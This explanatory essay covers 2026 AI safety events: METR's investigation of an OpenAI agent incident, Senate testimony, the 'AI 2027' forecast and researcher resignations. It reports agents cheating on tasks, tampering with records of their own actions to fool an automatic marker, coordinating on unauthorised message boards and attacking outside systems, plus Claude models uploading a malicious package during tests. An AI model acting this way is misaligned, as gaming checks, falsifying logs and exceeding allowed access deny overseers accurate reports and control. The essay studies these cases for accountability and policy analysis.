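| What the agents did, and how they reasoned about it | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |
| Whether they hid their actions | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances |
| Whether they worked together | How far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked |
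| Whether the test itself contributed | OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat |

OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The answer was useful, since the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, but it also drew attention to a cause outside the company. The excluded period also mattered because OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

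### What the investigators could and could not conclude

Wijk and colleagues established that the agents cooperated on a large scale and knew the attack was outside their task. They also corrected an early account of the motive, finding that the agents mostly wanted to understand how the marker worked. The agents were less interested in stealing answers, because many already believed their tasks had none.

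The investigators found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their data wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent had succeeded in small tests. Every agent that explained why was trying to fool the automatic marker, not people. The investigators found no large or subtle falsification, but they could not rule it out, because successful falsification might leave no trace.

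There was also far too much material for three people to read. If they had split the roughly 1,300 transcripts and worked eight hours a day for six days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, and many transcripts were millions of words long. They relied on AI agents for most of the reading and used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

Those AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the readers lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The totals for agents and messages are probably reliable, since the investigators could check them in several ways, but their explanations of why particular agents acted as they did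 are less reliable.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not, except where marked in the text. They also admitted in a footnote that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

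### Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo had been free to criticise OpenAI since he refused to sign its exit contract in 2024. On 30 September 2026, he and METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the incident. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman had declined an invitation.

Painter mainly reported what METR's investigation had found. He told the Senate that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Kokotajlo, who had no private data, attacked the terms of the investigation. He said that several swarms of agents had escaped control, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of them, for six days (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).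 He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death while forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Kokotajlo's complaint about scope is the stronger part of this criticism. OpenAI extended the visit each time the investigators found gaps, but extra days would not have allowed them to study the excluded incidents. METR had disclosed the same limits in its report. Kokotajlo turned them into an accusation, which would have been harder for METR because it hoped for OpenAI's cooperation next time.

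He recommended much greater transparency about what happens inside AI companies and a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share. The rest could go to customers and safety research.

Cutting research from 50 to 10 per cent of a company's computing power would reduce its research computing to a fifth of the previous level. But if total computing power then tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), research computing would return to its old level in about 18 months. The limit would still slow the company compared with a rival that had none. Enforcing it would require inspectors who could tell research from other work, so the second recommendation depends on the first.

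Senators from both parties worried that restrictions would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing gave Kokotajlo's proposals a national audience, but talks on a bipartisan safety bill had already stalled.

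### "AI 2027" as advocacy

Kokotajlo owed much of that audience to "AI 2027", a scenario he published in April 2025 with four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company whose AI takes over coding early in 2027 and AI research later that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and its AI kills humanity, and another in which the company slows down in time to keep control. The AI Futures Project, which relies on charitable donations, published research supplements to defend the dates.

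The scenario reached people who seldom read technical forecasts. Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. In the same interview, he worried that China would continue if the United States paused, so reading it had not persuaded him to support a slowdown.

One of the main objections concerned how the authors extended a trend. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI model completes half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. One of the curves behind "AI 2027" assumed that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

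*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 40 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that the starting point therefore hardly mattered, and that little reason had been given for choosing this shape. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the group later built a new model.

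The objection to the mathematics was sound, but progress did speed up, and by November 2026 METR was reporting a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The faster trend counts against critics who expected growth to level off, but it does not prove that the curve had the right shape.

Another objection was that a detailed story feels plausible because each step follows from the last, even though every added step makes the whole less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. "AI 2027" presented its scenario as one plausible path, and Kokotajlo's own central estimate at publication was 2028, but the title led readers to focus on a single year.

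At the end of 2025 the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo gave even odds that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but the revisions also show how uncertain the dates are. A campaign that relies on one of those dates could lose credibility if 2027 passes without the predicted events.

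### Can a forecasting record replace inside knowledge?

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, more than two years before he testified. By then the company had replaced the models he knew and many of its safety managers. Some inside knowledge stays relevant longer, such as how managers behave when a safety test could delay a launch, but listeners have reason to discount it a little more each year.

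A forecasting record can partly replace inside access. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo anticipated several later developments in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", including training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in steps. His best-known success therefore did not depend on inside access, and anyone can compare the post with what happened.

But it takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a skilled forecaster answers 70 per cent of difficult yes-or-no questions correctly, while someone who guesses gets half right. On ten questions, the skilled forecaster has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least seven right, and the guesser has a 17 per cent chance. If a forecaster chosen in advance gets at least seven right, the odds that they are skilled rise about fourfold. But among 100 people who only guess, about 17 would do that well,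 and journalists would probably interview them. Judging a lab by the one employee among thousands who resigns involves the same selection problem.

Forecasts on related questions also tend to succeed or fail together. Someone who in 2021 expected fast progress would have looked right about chatbots, coding and investment, but all three predictions would have come from the same belief. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take his next forecast seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether his proposed limit on computing power would work.

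A good record also does not give an overseer access to what a lab has hidden. In his testimony, Kokotajlo relied on estimates of how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic devote to research. Outsiders need information from the companies to make such estimates, so a group without privileged access depends on what labs choose to publish.

### Access and freedom to criticise

The organisations gave up different things in return for their influence.

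| Organisation | Access | Freedom to criticise |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal models, staff and private records, when a lab agrees | Can publish unwelcome findings, within the agreed scope and after the lab removes secrets |
| AVERI | Free use of models, and whatever companies choose to share | Can criticise how companies arrange audits without revealing private data |
| AI Futures Project | Public information only | Can attack companies directly, but cannot check their private claims |

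An evaluator's temptation to soften a report can be put as an inequality. Let *h* be the public benefit of including a harsh finding, *d* the amount by which it lowers the chance of being invited back, and *F* the benefit of that future access. An evaluator who cares only about the public good will include the finding if

*h* > *dF*

The evaluator can leave something out without being greedy or afraid. If future access would prevent a serious accident, *F* is large, and silence about a smaller fault can look like the responsible choice. This resembles Hirschman's official who stays in a bad government to prevent something worse. A legal right of access would bring *d* close to zero, because the company could no longer keep the evaluator from returning.

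Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to give METR access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, and they proposed a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to say by 24 September whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to any information. A lawsuit over the incident, which a safety group filed in California on 29 September, might eventually force the release of records that METR could only request.

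Personal ties create another difficulty. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out METR staff for their links to effective altruism. One of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board two weeks after the report appeared. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that a director's spouse was investigating his company, but it would be more useful to know when OpenAI first approached him.

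Evaluators cannot easily avoid such ties. Most of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at frontier labs, and their knowledge goes out of date unless people who left more recently join them. An Anthropic employee moved to METR shortly before Curi wrote. METR can disclose these relationships and keep staff off cases involving their relatives or recent employers, but it would find fewer faults if it hired nobody with lab experience.

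The White House has now asked companies to choose their own outside auditors. On 3 December 2026, its AI task force and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) set a deadline of 31 December for hiring them. Semafor called the underlying accord nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must also form an internal team to monitor its models and that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

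An auditor that accepts a fee has more to lose than METR, because *F* then includes next year's income as well as next year's access. Much will depend on whether the auditors' contracts let them choose which incidents to examine, question staff in private and publish their findings. AVERI's assurance levels would help outsiders compare the six arrangements if the companies disclose the terms.

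## The resignations of 2026: Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

Evaluators such as METR can examine only what a lab agrees to show them. Three researchers who resigned in 2026 took their concerns directly to the public. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week of February, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. None of them published internal company records, so audiences had to judge them by their arguments, what they gave up and whether their colleagues backed them.

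### Two resignations in one week

Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards. On 9 February he posted a two-page, footnoted letter on X, saying that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he worried about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI, had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reports that he had also found it hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions, but he named no decision that had gone against them.

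Hitzig, a research scientist, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay later that week, citing OpenAI's move to put advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". Selling advertising gives a company a reason to make users dependent on its product, because it earns more when they use it more. It could also use what they had confided to influence them in ways she said "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected commercial pressure to weaken such promises over time, and thought OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes.

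Outsiders can test much of this. A regulator could put the same questions to ChatGPT with and without advertising, and ask OpenAI whether it trains the model to keep people talking. Sharma's letter contained nothing similar for a regulator to test and little for Anthropic to answer, and neither outlet reported a reply from the company. OpenAI did not respond to ABC15's request for comment, so its earlier promises about advertising had to serve as its answer to Hitzig.

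Tech Brew covered both exits alongside those of two xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, and presented them as a pattern of safety staff leaving over ethics. But Wu and Ba had posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that he had pushed them out. Grouping the four departures made the week look more like a single protest than it was, and left less room for Hitzig's argument. The article ended with a complaint about employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset".

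### What Coxon said

Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher whose job was to make models more capable. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected both companies to have superhuman systems soon that could hack anything and acquire real power. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. The technology blogger paddo (2026) quotes two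 more of his posts in *I Agree With Jacob*. In one, Coxon objected to launching the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). In the other, he suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

His most quoted claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press admit their fear in private. This claim is about what people think, so it could be true even if their fear is groundless. An anonymous survey of lab staff would be better evidence for or against it than his memory of conversations.

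Coxon was more precise in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. He also thought that people at the company were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said it was not currently cutting corners. He told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what models could already do (Zeteo, 2026).

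These answers are in tension with "Neither company is acting responsibly". He seems to have meant that joining the race is irresponsible however carefully a company runs it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him similarly, as saying that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it. That position is coherent, and it is an attack on the reasoning Anthropic's founders use to justify the company. Someone who read only the first post could easily have taken it for a report of misconduct.

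### Four months and some shares

Coxon spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Paddo, citing the Daily Caller, says he started in July, which would mean he stayed about two months, and some critics said six weeks. Coxon's own figure is at least consistent with the six-month vesting rule he described. On any of these figures, he had little time to see how Anthropic behaved when safety and speed conflicted. *'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), correctly divided the three years between the two companies, but Fortune's headline for it placed all three at "the lab".

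Giving up his Anthropic shares was good evidence that Coxon wasn't trying to profit by raising the company's valuation. Anyone who wanted money as well as publicity could have waited until November. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. That equity would probably lose value if governments banned further progress, so he was partly arguing against his own interests, though he could still gain if talk of immensely powerful AI attracts investors. Outsiders would need to know the size of both holdings to judge what his exit cost him.

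Coxon had worried about AI for years while helping to build it. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, while he was at school. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. Coxon told Axios that the pressure to win, combined with models becoming harder to monitor, brought him to his breaking point. For example, models' awareness that someone was testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

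### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

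Two other Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon's account. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both replies.

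Hubinger's estimate does not support Coxon's date. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's period runs to 2036. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, a little over 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. This is only a rough conversion, because Hubinger said "more than" 10 per cent and may think some years are much more dangerous than others. His figure was also less unusual than it sounded. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

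Even so, Hubinger's agreement is better evidence than Coxon's exit. Frontier labs employ thousands of people, so someone was likely to resign in alarm eventually. Outsiders who wanted to ask one person about alignment at Anthropic would probably have chosen Hubinger in advance, because he knew far more about the subject than a new pretraining researcher did. Research leaders also usually have good reasons to say that their work is going well, so when one of them admits that his company has no plan, he most likely believes it.

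The 10 per cent figure is weaker evidence. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to become alignment researchers, and colleagues who discuss the same arguments every day do not form their opinions independently. Employees who disagreed with Coxon also had less reason to post. The three replies and a July letter, in which more than 1,100 lab employees asked for ways to pace AI development, leave little doubt that many people building AI are seriously worried. They offer expert opinion on whether that worry is justified, but no measurement of the risk.

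The replies also show that Anthropic's staff could talk about human extinction under their own names while the company was preparing to sell shares. In Hirschman's 1970 model an exit removes a voice, but here one exit prompted several people who stayed to speak up, as in his 1993 revision. They described a danger, though, and did not oppose a particular decision. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Lyndon Johnson's officials had also let their doubters speak without changing course.

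Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, whereas Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic employees therefore hardly need to persuade Amodei that AI is dangerous, but the replies do not show whether they can persuade him to slow down more than he already intends to. His six-week training delay came more than two months later.

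### Objections to the warning

Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what AI's leaders believe. Forlini complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that he gave regulators no emails, no screenshots and no example of a manager ignoring a warning. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he described broad ideas rather than specific wrongdoing.

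Krietzberg's description is accurate and fits what Coxon told Axios. Coxon left publicly, but nothing he published made him a whistleblower. Forlini is too harsh when she writes that he does not say what people should do. He had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, and he told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing on limits on AI that improves itself, with international agreements to follow.

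Anthropic gave overseers more specifics the next day, 9 September, when it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic said it had searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It also admitted that it had been too confident in saying the models thought they were in a simulation. A regulator could ask for the transcripts and check each of these statements.

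Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asked whether Coxon would have done more good by staying to raise his concerns from within. A resignation is most harmful when a lab loses someone whose caution affects its decisions. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months, in a job that made models stronger, so his leaving probably did little to make the company less cautious. The argument for staying is much stronger for someone in Hubinger's position.

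Huamani notes that other sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the shares he lost support that claim. Hubinger's admission also seems an unlikely form of marketing. But a sincere warning can still help a company. Anthropic recruits people who want to work somewhere that takes the danger seriously, and a public argument among its staff about extinction may strengthen its reputation for doing so.

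Coxon planned his publicity. Gizmodo reports that he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and he then spoke to Axios, CNN, Time and WIRED. Arranging coverage with a newspaper is common and is not evidence that campaigners were involved. Like the GE engineers' planned announcement, it is weak evidence about his sincerity.

### Why this post spread

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September, by paddo's count. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. The number of people who saw each post may be lower than its view count, since one user can see a post several times.

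The content cannot explain the difference, because better-known researchers had already said much the same. Paddo credits the replies from Coxon's colleagues, which made one man's claim closer to an official admission. That may be right, but Hubinger replied so quickly that it is hard to tell how far the post would have spread without him. Coxon told WIRED that it was mostly timing, and pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping from tests. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres during the year, so many of them were ready to hear bad news about the industry.

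Lichtenberg also describes the less flattering possibility of an information cascade, in which people copy one another because the crowd seems to know more than they do. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a warning is true, and hints are right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two people both declare the warning true, a third whose own hint points the other way should still agree with them, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone who follows faces the same choice, so a million endorsements may contain little more information than the first two.

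A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the number of views is useless as evidence about AI. Endorsements are better evidence when they come from people with knowledge of their own, such as Hubinger. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, but she had no such knowledge to add.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had recently introduced a bill on advanced AI, wrote that it was time for Congress "to get off the sidelines", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). But the week before, the Trump administration had won unanimous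 support from the G20 countries for guidelines that favoured lighter regulation.

Senator Bernie Sanders promised on 9 September to introduce a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development, pointing out that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity. Coxon was a timely example, but Sanders had wanted such restrictions before the resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, published just after Coxon resigned, says that he had recently proposed a ban on superintelligent models. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also mentions recent legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight was in place.

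Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). The bill came fifteen days after Coxon's posts, a short time to design a government department and a new crime, so much of the work was probably done before them.

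The bill also went further than Coxon, who had suggested a temporary ban on improving models and limits on AI that builds better AI. The bill has not become law. In November, Reason reported that Casar was calling a narrower ban on AI self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to Coxon's proposal, though Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also singled out self-improvement as a danger.

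So much else happened that summer that it is hard to isolate the effect of one resignation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 lab employees call for ways to pace AI development |
| 6 September | Pachocki calls for slower development and binding rules |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces that its AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and reveals that it is training a much stronger model. Coxon resigns that evening |
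| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the four Claude incidents |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

A senator who became more worried about AI in September could have been reacting to any of these events. The clearest sign of Coxon's influence would be a politician who changed position and cited Coxon's resignation as the reason. Sanders had not changed position. Cruz is a more interesting case because many in his party opposed new restrictions, but his remark didn't commit him to anything.

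### What the polls can show

Public opinion was also turning against data centres before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg reports that three organisations tracking attitudes to data centres all found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before the resignation, 64 per cent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity bills. Other polls found at least 71 per cent opposed to a data centre in their own area. The backlash crossed party lines. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed data centres but moved to pause or restrict them over the summer.

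These polls help explain why the public was receptive, but they cannot measure fear of extinction. Someone may oppose a data centre because of its electricity use without ever thinking about superintelligence. To find an effect of the resignation, a pollster would have to ask the same question about AI risk shortly before and after 8 September, and report the answers by party.

Even that comparison would miss a modest change. A poll of 1,000 Americans might include about 350 Republicans. The results for Republicans in two such polls would have to differ by more than about 7 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A larger difference could still be due to the mathematical result or the security incidents. Any shift in opinion might also fade, since the corrections in Berinsky's experiments lost much of their effect within weeks.

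### Coxon after Anthropic

Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry. In September he told WIRED that he admired "AI 2027" and might write similar independent commentary. If AI did not get out of control, he said, he might work for an auditor or another outside body that makes AI companies more transparent. His recent experience training frontier models could be useful to an auditor, because he would know which records a pretraining team keeps and which questions its managers would find hard to answer. As a commentator he would have a far larger audience than most former researchers, but what he learned in four months at Anthropic would become less relevant with each new model.
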